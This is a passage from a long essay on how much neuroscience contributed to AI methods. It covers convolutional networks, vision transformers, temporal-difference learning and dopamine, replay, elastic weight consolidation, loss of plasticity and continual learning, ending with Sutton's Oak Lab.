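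The variety in the 1959 recordings is only weak evidence against weight sharing in the cortex, because a convolutional network also contains many different detectors (Fukushima's had 24 in each layer) and a sample of 45 cells cannot show whether each type recurs across the visual field. The 1974 result is stronger evidence, because it shows that receptive fields change systematically with position, which weight sharing rules out. Even so, a rough version of the idea may have come from neuroscience. Martin and Pittman took from Hubel and Wiesel's later work that the visual cortex essentially repeats each line detector across the visual field, and they described shared weights as biologically plausible. Making the copies exact was an engineer's simplification, and it accounts for most of the reduction in weights.

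The training method did not come from the recordings either. The neocognitron learned without labels, by strengthening the connections into whichever cells responded most. Le Cun and colleagues replaced this with backpropagation, which they thought more suitable for sorting pictures into known classes. The basic mathematics of backpropagation had appeared in control theory in the early 1960s. Neuroscience therefore gave convolutional networks a prior about pictures, namely that useful features are local and build up in layers, but not a new learning algorithm, which Byrnes and others hope to find in the cortex.

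The timing test is harder to apply because several people were moving towards the same design for other reasons. Connecting units to small patches of a picture goes back to the perceptron, an early learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at about the time of Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. Le Cun and colleagues credited weight sharing to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986, and justified it by arguing that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. They cited the neocognitron but none of the recordings. In 1989 Shawe-Taylor arrived at shared weights through the mathematics of symmetry. Banks and post offices also had an obvious use for machines that read handwriting.

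Defenders of neuroscience can reply that people might never have tried layers of local feature detectors without the recordings. Rosenblatt was trying to model the brain, so the perceptron was not invented independently of neuroscience. For years engineers could not train networks with many layers well, and the visual cortex was the best reason to believe such networks could recognise anything. Fukushima says the visual system suggested his network's structure.

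Engineers would eventually have found line and edge detectors in their own networks, even without recordings from the visual cortex. When Martin and Pittman trained networks with shared weights on letters and digits, the networks developed detectors like those in the cortex, though nobody had specified them. Mori and Weber report that Ingrosso and Goldt showed in 2022 that local detectors can emerge even in fully connected networks. The recordings probably brought convolutional networks forward by some years, but it is hard to argue that they were indispensable.

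### When data are plentiful

The next major design, the transformer, owed much less to the brain, and its way of processing text did not come from measurements of neurons. It solved a problem in training recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word, and during training the error signal has to travel back through every step, so it can fade away or grow out of control. As Buonomano explains in The Transmitter, a transformer avoids this by taking in all the words at once and labelling each with its position. It has no working memory, so it has to reread the whole text, including what it has just written, each time it adds a word.

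*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) applied the transformer to pictures. Its *vision transformer* cuts a picture into small squares and treats them like the words of a sentence, so any square can exchange information with any other from the first layer on. This drops locality, the part of the convolutional design that came most clearly from Hubel and Wiesel, but keeps a form of weight sharing, because the same weights process every square. In its experiments, vision transformers trained on about 300 million pictures needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same performance.

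Convolutional networks do better than vision transformers when training data is limited. According to *IBiT* (2025), vision transformers need between 14 million and 300 million images in pre-training to outperform convolutional networks, which remain the usual choice in specialised fields with small datasets. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) describes earlier comparisons the same way.

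Vision transformers did not overtake convolutional networks as decisively as these results suggest. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), modernised convolutional networks did as well as or better than vision transformers of similar size, even after training on a large collection of pictures. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures. These networks were as accurate as vision transformers trained with the same compute, and the best classified 90.4% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. Locality is therefore unnecessary but not harmful when data are plentiful, and the idea borrowed from the cortex matters most when data are scarce. This favours neuroscience, since anyone trying to match a child's sample efficiency has to work with scarce data.

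Recent work supports this. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) describes VIOLIN, a method that gives a vision transformer information about which squares of an image lie near each other. VIOLIN only marginally improved larger models trained from scratch on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures, but it substantially improved already trained models, even those with hundreds of millions of parameters, when they were adapted to new tasks with little data. In *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026), training a vision transformer to imitate a convolutional network gave a similar benefit when pictures were scarce. VIOLIN takes its information from space-filling curves, lines that mathematicians devised to pass through every square of a grid, so engineers no longer need brain recordings to supply this particular prior.

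## Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The other success often credited to neuroscience is *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, in which a program learns from the gap between one prediction and the next. It bears more directly on the search for a missing algorithm than convolution does, because it is a learning rule rather than a prior about images. In the 1990s neuroscientists realised that the rule produces nearly the same pattern as the firing of brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. But engineers already had the rule by then, so any contribution from the study of brains must lie in earlier experiments on animal behaviour or in how engineers later benefited from the match.

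### How the error moves from the juice to the bell

For each situation, or *state*, a TD program stores a value V, which is its prediction of all the reward still to come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the predictions are right, the value of the current state equals the reward that arrives next plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The error measures how far this is from being true:

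error = reward + γ·V(next state) − V(current state)

The program then changes V(current state) to shrink the error.

Suppose a bell rings at an unpredictable moment, a light comes on a second later, and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives a second after that and ends the trial. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every value starts at 0, and the program corrects each prediction by the whole error. The error at the light corrects V(bell), and the error at the juice corrects V(light). The value of the moment before the bell stays at 0, because nothing signals that the bell is coming.

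| Trial | Error at the bell | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V(bell) afterwards | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

In three trials the error has moved from the juice to the bell. If the juice fails to arrive on the fourth trial, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1. Real programs correct only part of each error because a single trial can be misleading. The error therefore moves gradually. A program that corrected half of each error would have errors of about 0.2 at the bell, 0.45 at the light and 0.25 at the juice on the third trial.

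Temporal-difference (TD) learning can save data by learning one prediction from a later one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagined a board game in which an unfamiliar position leads to a familiar one that has ended in defeat nine times out of ten, but this time the player happens to win. A program that learns only from final results would rate the unfamiliar position as a win. A TD program would give it the familiar position's 10% chance of winning, which is probably closer to the truth. This advantage disappears if passing through the unfamiliar position improves the player's chances from the familiar one.

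Sutton also tested the idea on a random walk along a row of seven squares. The walker starts in the middle and steps left or right at random until it reaches one end, and the program predicts from each square the chance of finishing on the right. Sutton made 100 sets of ten walks and trained each method on a set repeatedly until its predictions settled. The pure TD method made the smallest errors, and the method that learned only from final results made the largest. Learning only from final results fitted the ten walks as closely as possible, but TD learning predicted new walks better because it uses the fact that a walker's future depends only on the current square. When Sutton trained each method on the walks just once, the best results came from a version that also passed part of each error back to earlier squares.

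### Rats, checkers and control theory

Psychologists were using prediction errors well before 1988. In a *blocking* experiment, a rat first learns that a light means food. The experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, followed by the same food, and the rat learns nothing about the sound. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained such results with a simple rule:

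change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (reward received − total strength of all cues present)

If the light already predicts all the food, the bracket is zero and the sound gains no value. But because the Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, it can't represent when a reward will arrive or explain how a bell that comes before the light can acquire value from the light alone.

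Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, at the University of Massachusetts, took up the problem of timing. Their project began in late 1979 and explored the ideas of A. Harry Klopf, who thought that individual neurons might seek reward. Klopf had set this out in a 1972 report for an American air force laboratory, titled *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* according to Chess Programming Wiki's *A. Harry Klopf*. In 1981 Sutton and Barto published a model of conditioning, the kind of learning that blocking experiments study. In 1988 Sutton published the general algorithm, with the first proof that a TD method converges on the right predictions.

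Gershman compares the 1981 paper with a chapter that Sutton and Barto published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same animal experiments, but only the chapter used the TD algorithm. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, they found it by slowly working out what problem a learner has to solve, and the solution then gave them a better theory of animal learning.

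That argument assumes a sharper break than Sutton described. In 1988 Sutton listed the 1981 model among earlier uses of TD methods, which suggests that conditioning experiments helped produce a first version. But Sutton and Barto did not yet understand why the method worked. Sutton explained that, until then, researchers had studied TD methods only as parts of larger systems, and that nobody had proved that one would settle on correct predictions.

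A better argument for Gershman's conclusion is that engineers had developed much of the algorithm without studying animals. Sutton traced the earliest use of a TD method to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next. The mathematician Richard Bellman had already written down the relation between the value of a state and the value of the next one in the 1950s, to design controllers for machines. Ian Witten combined the two ideas in a 1977 paper on adaptive controllers. Sutton credited Witten with first proposing to update a prediction of discounted reward from this kind of error, though the convergence theorem that Witten sketched now appears to be false.

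Even the calculation in the Rescorla–Wagner rule appeared in engineering first. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a rule for adjusting electronic filters that multiplies each input by the difference between the actual and the predicted result. Psychologists found their version independently.

Psychology contributed more to posing the problem that TD learning solves than to deriving its formula. The idea that a learner should strengthen whatever leads to satisfaction goes back to Edward Thorndike's work on animals around 1900, and the term "reinforcement" entered the field through a 1927 translation of Pavlov. During the 1960s and 1970s few engineers worked on learning by trial and error, and Samuel's and Witten's ideas had not been brought together. Sutton and Barto revived the subject after coming to it through theories of animal learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) also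 wrote, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, that data on animal behaviour originally inspired the algorithm. Without psychology, TD learning may well have arrived several years later.

Under the priority test, neuroscience deserves a fair share of the credit for TD learning if it includes the study of behaviour, but almost none if it means only measuring brains, because no recording settled any part of the design. Sutton's 1988 paper would probably have appeared even if brain recordings had stopped in 1970.

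### The signal in the monkey's brain

Wolfram Schultz had been recording from single dopamine cells in awake monkeys since the 1980s. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing fell well below its normal rate exactly when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. These responses match the worked example above, including the −1 for the missing drop.

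Walker writes in *Memory and the Brain* that Peter Dayan, then at the Salk Institute in California, recognised Schultz's pattern as a signal that AI researchers already knew. Other neuroscientists were slow to accept the idea. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the first paper on it was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996.

The 1997 paper explained old data and also made predictions. If a first light always comes before a second light, which always comes before juice, trained cells should respond only to the first light, and their firing should dip if the second light doesn't appear. A separate experiment had already shown that the cells respond again to juice that comes half a second earlier or later than usual, and that their firing dips at the usual time only when the juice is late.

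The match was incomplete, as Schultz and colleagues acknowledged. To make the model work, they assumed that the brain keeps a separate signal for every moment after the light, each with its own adjustable weight, though almost nothing was known about how brains represent such intervals. Dopamine cells also responded the same way to juice and apple, and mostly did not respond to unpleasant puffs of air. An animal that relied on this signal alone could not tell which reward it had missed, so it might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

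Engineers were already using TD learning before the dopamine finding. By 1995 Gerald Tesauro had combined TD learning with a neural network in a backgammon program that played far better than any earlier program. The dopamine finding changed neuroscience much more than it changed machine learning.

### From Atari games to mice

Events followed the same order two decades later. Ordinary TD learning predicts only an average, so a coin toss for 10 or nothing has the same value as a certain 5. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, had their program predict the probability of each possible total instead, an approach that others have since developed as *distributional RL*. They replaced the value V with a random quantity Z, the total reward that actually follows:

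Z(now) has the same distribution as reward + γ·Z(next)

Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeated updates approach the correct distribution if the program keeps to one way of playing. They also proved that when the program is changing its choices in order to improve, the average still converges but the distribution around it may not. Even so, the method achieved the best results up to that time on a number of Atari video games. Mathematicians had already studied distributions of reward since the 1970s, and engineers had used them for special purposes such as avoiding risk.

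Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, did significantly better on the same games with a set of predictors that react unequally to good and bad surprises. A predictor that moves up by 0.9 when the result beats its prediction and down by 0.1 when the result falls short settles at a level that one result in ten exceeds, because there the movements cancel on average (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A pessimistic predictor with the numbers reversed settles at a level that nine results in ten exceed. Enough predictors with different pairs of numbers together trace out the whole distribution of results.

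Nobody could fully explain why this helped so much when the program still chose its actions by the average. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses a suggestion from Bellemare and colleagues that the extra predictions may help by giving the neural network more to learn from. The gains had appeared almost entirely in programs with large networks, so it was unclear whether they would hold in simpler settings.

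In a 2020 Nature paper, Dabney and others at DeepMind, with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, tested whether dopamine cells work in a similar way. Mice received drinks of seven different sizes at random. The cells switched from a dip to a burst at different sizes of drink, whereas they should all have switched at the same size if every cell compared the drink with the same average. Some cells burst for all but the smallest drinks, while others dipped for all but the largest. In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a drink. Some cells responded to the 50% smell almost as strongly as to the 90% one, while others responded to it hardly more than to the 10% one.

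The theory also predicted, less obviously, that the optimistic cells should respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, and the researchers found this relationship across the cells. They could also reconstruct the approximate spread of drink sizes from the firing alone, which is difficult to explain as noise. Uchida's laboratory had made the recordings years earlier for other studies, one of which concluded that dopamine cells share a common response. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues had also described the cells as fairly uniform, and neuroscientists noticed the variety once an algorithm gave them a reason to look for it.

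In 2025 Masset, Tano and colleagues reported, also in Nature, that dopamine cells in mice differ in how steeply they discount future rewards, as if each had its own discount factor, γ. Engineers had again used the idea earlier, in 2019, when Fedus and colleagues trained Atari-playing programs to predict rewards with many discount factors at once.

The research most likely to break this pattern disputes the TD account itself. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues, in Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, argued from recordings in mice that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to its cause, not predict forward from a cue. The same laboratory later found that mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when the rewards came ten times further apart. A standard TD program uses the same step size however long the wait, so this is a hint about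 sample efficiency from animal experiments. But the mice that learned from fewer rewards took about as long overall, and it is not clear that a program that scaled its step size with the wait would learn harder tasks from less data.

### Confirming an algorithm instead of suggesting one

Hassabis and colleagues put inspiration for new algorithms first among the benefits of neuroscience. Gershman proposes a more modest use, which he calls *convergence*. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. Gershman warns against turning this evidence into a single score for engineers to maximise, and he does not think convergence is necessary or sufficient for a good algorithm.

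He expects it to help most when ordinary benchmarks cannot separate the candidates. That was not the situation in the dopamine research. TD learning had already proved strong at backgammon before 1997, and distributional RL had done so on Atari before 2020, so engineers did not need evidence from the brain to choose either one. Convergence could help researchers choose among the competing theories of the cortex's algorithm, but only if one of them is right.

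Gershman concedes that studying brains may help with particular goals, especially reducing energy use. When Harvard set up its Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the directors did not take his advice.

The brain may use an algorithm that doesn't explain its efficiency. Tsividis and colleagues found that a deep RL program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on most of their games, and that program also learns from TD errors. If dopamine cells send much the same signal, the human advantage must come largely from what the rest of the brain does with it, which could depend on the concepts it uses to describe a game or the world model it plans with. We can learn little about either from the dopamine recordings.

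## Replay, forgetting and continual learning

An English speaker who learns Spanish at 40 can still speak English, and knowing English helps her learn Spanish. Standard neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, so engineers usually train them once, on everything together, and then stop. Continual learning may explain part of the human advantage in sample efficiency, because a learner that keeps what it knows has less to learn each time. Neuroscientists have detailed theories of how brains do this, and AI researchers have credited two ideas from neuroscience, replay and the protection of important connections, with leading to working algorithms.

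### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the abrupt loss of an old skill while a network learns a new one. Suppose a program predicts how hot a dish is by adding a number for chilli to a number for yoghurt, both initially 0. In task A it learns that plain curry is hot (1), so the chilli number rises to 1. In task B it learns that curry with yoghurt is mild (0). It first predicts 1 for this dish, and standard training splits the correction equally between the two numbers because both ingredients are present. The chilli number falls to 0.5 and the yoghurt number to −0.5. The program now correctly predicts 0 for curry with yoghurt, but its prediction for plain curry has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

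| Training | Chilli | Yoghurt | Plain curry (should be 1) | Curry with yoghurt (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Task A, then task B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both tasks in turn, many times | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and −1 would have worked for both dishes. The program missed them because nothing in task B showed that the chilli number mattered elsewhere. If it keeps alternating between the dishes, each round halves the remaining error. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of forgetting in 1989, when they taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. The network forgot how to add 1 within a few rounds of practising adding 2.

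A network can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn anything new. Unlike forgetting, which resembles losing your French as you learn Spanish, this resembles becoming unable to learn any new language. One cause is that some units become permanently inactive. A common type of unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If training pushes the unit's weights so far that the total is negative for every example, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the error, so backpropagation never corrects them, and the network has one fewer unit to learn with.

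### Replay in rats and in Atari games

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of *complementary learning systems*, in which the brain avoids forgetting by using two memory systems that learn at different speeds. In their theory, the hippocampus, a small structure beneath the cortex, records each event quickly. Later, often during sleep, it replays the events to the cortex, which changes only a little each time and so blends new knowledge with old. This would explain why people with a damaged hippocampus lose recent memories but keep many older ones. A year earlier, Matthew Wilson and McNaughton had found that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while the rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards.

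McClelland and colleagues taught an artificial neural network about various plants and animals, then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. Teaching it the penguin alone damaged its knowledge of the other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the rest, the network learned more slowly but kept what it knew. They suggested that the cortex learns slowly to protect existing knowledge in the same way. Their theory, the best known of how brains avoid forgetting, is thus based partly on a fault that researchers had found in computer models.

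Engineers were replaying experience before the theory appeared. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin, at Carnegie Mellon University, used RL to train a simulated creature to find food and avoid enemies. The creature stored what happened to it and trained on the stored events repeatedly, a method Lin called *experience replay*. Lin had two practical reasons. Discarding an experience after one use is wasteful, especially if it was rare or painful, and a network forgets situations it has not encountered recently. In 2005 Martin Riedmiller stored a program's whole experience and trained a network on it repeatedly so that it could learn control tasks from little data.

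DeepMind made replay famous with a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen. The program kept the last million frames of play, and after every fourth action it trained on 32 moments picked at random, so it used each moment about eight times. Picking at random also broke up runs of nearly identical frames, which make training unstable. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the program scored about 317 points with replay and about 10 without it.

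DeepMind changed its account of where replay came from between two versions of this work. The 2013 version credited Lin and did not mention the brain as a source. The 2015 version, published in *Nature* with the neuroscientists Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran among the new authors, called replay "biologically inspired" and cited the theory of complementary learning systems. In their 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that such theories had directly inspired replay.

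The three tests of origin mostly favour the engineers. On priority, neuroscience can claim the general idea, since David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus stores the day's events and passes them to the cortex during sleep. Lin's argument did not depend on that idea, however. No brain measurement set the size of the program's store or the way it sampled from the store. The program sampled at random, whereas a rat's hippocampus tends to replay events in order. On timing, Lin had published 23 years before the *Nature* paper, and Riedmiller was an author of the 2013 version. The program already used replay, though the neuroscientists at DeepMind may have given their colleagues more confidence in it.

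Engineers have since built programs that learn much more from each stored moment, such as the game-playing program EfficientZero. Flourish, a laboratory that looks to the brain for its algorithms, is designing memory systems modelled on the hippocampus. But programs that use replay avoid forgetting by not learning continually in the full sense. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) that a store of old experience turns reinforcement learning into something close to ordinary training on a fixed collection of data. The store also grows with the number of tasks, unless the program throws some of it away.

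### Protecting the connections that matter

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted a method that needed no store. They started from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the tiny spines on its neurons, where synapses sit, grow larger. The larger spines persist for months while the animal learns other things, and when experimenters shrink them, the mouse loses the skill. The team's method, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), likewise makes the weights that matter most to an old task harder to change. While the network learns task B, it minimises this quantity:

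L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how much the error on task A would grow if the weight moved, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The second term pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more to task A.

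In the curry example, F is the square of each ingredient's amount in task A. It is 1 for chilli and 0 for yoghurt, so only the chilli number has a spring. Training on task B moves the yoghurt number to −1 and leaves the chilli number at 1, so the program gets both dishes right. If both numbers had equally stiff springs and λ were 1, training would stop with the chilli number at ⅔ and the yoghurt number at −⅓, and the program would get each dish wrong by a third.

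Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same in real networks. They made a series of tasks from images of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight in place equally strongly protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in error, whereas earlier methods had handled two at most.

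They also trained one network on ten Atari games, moving from game to game and sometimes returning to earlier ones. Each game's score was capped at 1, which meant human level, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the program never remained able to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, though it did not match ten networks each trained on a single game. Besides EWC, the program had a small replay store for each game, some parameters used for only one game, and a separate module that identified the game on the screen.

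Elastic weight consolidation has a better claim to a brain origin than replay does. The mouse experiments came first, and they suggested protecting some connections and leaving others free instead of storing data. They did not show how to calculate which connections matter, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues took from Bayes' rule. What the network learned from task A becomes its prior for task B, and approximating this prior with a bell curve centred on the old weights gives a squared penalty for moving away from them. David MacKay had used the same approximation on neural networks in 1992. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, traces the squared penalty itself to synapses, which overstates what the mouse experiments contributed. Engineers could have derived the formula any time after 1992 but did not, so the experiments may have brought it forward.

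Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has proved less useful than its fame suggests. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it slightly slows the learning of new tasks. In a harder test in 2019, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks on the ten digits two at a time, then tested whether they could tell which of the ten each picture showed. Networks using EWC scored about 20%, which a network can reach by remembering only the last pair. Networks that also trained on imitations of the earlier digits, a form of replay, scored above 90%.

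### Networks that stop learning

Replay and EWC address forgetting. Whether a network can keep learning new tasks is a separate question, and the clearest evidence on it comes from machine learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes an experiment in which a network was given a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, by going through 1,200 pictures 250 times. The researchers then tested it on 200 new pictures and moved on to another pair. They paired the categories at random, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones.

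In the 2023 version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers. Changing the step size, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

Two further experiments used more realistic training. In one, a larger network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. Up to about 40 kinds, it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, so its earlier learning helped. After that it fell behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by a standard RL method. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, and most of its network's units had become inactive.

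Several popular techniques made the problem worse, including Adam, the usual way of adjusting step sizes, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. L2 regularisation, an old technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, often helped a great deal. A network trained this way was still improving after 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks.

The Alberta team did better still with *continual backpropagation*, which is ordinary backpropagation plus a small, steady supply of fresh units. After each example the program updates a score for every hidden unit:

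score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.003 to its score. Every so often the program takes the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to 0, so the change does not disturb what the network already does. The new unit would then have the lowest score and be replaced at once, so the program does not replace it for a set number of updates. In the object-recognition experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the program replaced a fraction of 10⁻⁵ of them at each step, or about one unit every 200 steps. This eliminated the loss of plasticity, and the network finished with 76% accuracy on all 100 kinds of object.

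Continual backpropagation drew little on brain measurements. The *Nature* paper traces it to a line of programs that generate and test features, starting with Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium in 1959, and compares it with trial and error in evolution and behaviour. Rodents grow new neurons in the hippocampus throughout life, so a neuroscientist might have suggested something similar, but the Alberta team did not get their method from that. Psychologists discovered the problem the method addresses when, around 2000, several groups found that simple networks learned late additions to their training set less well than the original examples.

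The results do not show that the largest AI systems lose plasticity. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, and that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. If a company updates a model only a few times before replacing it, the model may never reach the point where learning fails.

### Changing a model's weights during use

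A released language model's weights normally stay fixed, so a chatbot's apparent memory is usually stored text. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains that Claude keeps information about a user in a separate database and consults it like an attached file. Such notes can be very effective. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its own reasoning. But notes take up space and attention, and the model has to reread them each time.

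In *test-time training*, a model changes its weights as it works. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT fine-tuned a model on each ARC puzzle, using practice problems made from the puzzle's few examples, and raised its accuracy up to sixfold. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues applied the idea to long documents. Their model predicts each next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts some of its weights, which then hold a compressed version of what it has read. The team optimized the starting weights for the model's performance after these adjustments, so its initial training taught it how to learn from a document. A model with 3 billion parameters used documents of up to 128,000 tokens about as well as a transformer that rereads everything, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length.

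These methods improve sample efficiency within a task but do not solve continual learning, because the model discards its changes when the puzzle or document ends. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, shows what happens when a model keeps its changes. The model wrote study notes on a passage and trained on them, which raised its score on questions about the passage from 33% to 47% when it answered without seeing the text. As it studied more passages in sequence, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

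Google's *Nested Learning*, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues presented in November 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each with its own speed. Parts that change every few words are meant to hold the immediate context, and parts that change rarely to hold lasting knowledge. In small-scale tests, a model built this way, called Hope, predicted text better than standard transformers.

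In its announcement, Google called the human brain the gold standard for continual learning, and the mix of fast and slow parts resembles McClelland's theory. By the design test, though, neuroscience contributed little, because no measurement of the brain determined the number of speeds or the rule for changing each part. Test-time training also has an engineering precedent from 2010, when Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues let a language model keep updating its weights during testing because this improved its predictions.

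### Oak Lab and the cure for forgetting

Sutton left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The cure he described combines the new units supplied by continual backpropagation with a separate step size for each weight. The program learns these step sizes from experience, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives.

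In the curry example, a program that had learned a tiny step size for chilli would put nearly all of the correction on yoghurt, much as EWC does. But EWC measures importance at the end of each task, so it has to know when a task ends, whereas Sutton's program would learn step sizes from an unbroken stream of experience. Sutton published the basic algorithm, IDBD, in 1992. It increases a weight's step size when successive corrections keep pointing the same way and reduces it when they keep cancelling out, so the program learns to ignore inputs that carry only noise.

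Published results support parts of this. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) reports that on simple problems IDBD consistently improved its step sizes, while Adam and a similar method did not. *SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024) combines learned step sizes with TD learning and reports more accurate predictions than existing TD algorithms. Oak Lab's first research post extended IDBD to neural networks. According to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), this version found the real pattern in noisy data where standard training failed.

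None of this cures forgetting in a large network. The *Nature* experiments did not test for forgetting. In the ImageNet series the researchers checked only the current pair of objects, and in the object-recognition experiment they deliberately kept the old pictures in the training set. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab hopes to put the two parts together well "in the next couple years". Javed added that developers could not apply the method to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because the step sizes have to develop along with the knowledge.

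Oak Lab also aims mainly for compute efficiency. Its programs learn from each moment as it comes and never store or replay it, which saves a great deal of calculation and memory. Lin introduced replay because using an experience only once wastes it, so a program without replay has to learn more from each moment to be as sample-efficient as one with it. That may be possible, since in 2024 other researchers at Alberta built RL programs that learned this way and matched the sample efficiency of programs that train on stored batches. Both kinds of program still need far more data than people do.

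Oak Lab's stated goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, since keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. Sutton expects computers to become 100 times more efficient in five to ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would then meet the goal. At his assumed rate of one doubling every 18 months, a 100-fold gain takes about ten years, and five years would bring only a tenfold gain. Sutton and Javed treat animals as inspiration but not as a constraint, and apart from the 20 watts, little in their plan depends on how brains work.

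### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning is already useful in narrow settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, during which the company introduced 25 product configurations. The factory's machines produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain on it repeatedly. Models that learned each new configuration while retaining the old ones predicted better than alternatives including simple further training and a separate model for each configuration, and they reduced cost indicators by more than 40%.

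Companies that sell general-purpose models mostly avoid the problem. When they have substantial new data, they have usually trained a new network on the old and new data together, which works for the same reason that alternating the two curries does. Javed cites the programming tool Cursor as a partial exception, because it updates its code-completion model from the combined activity of many users. He says a model updated on one person's examples, one at a time, would lose much of what it had learned.

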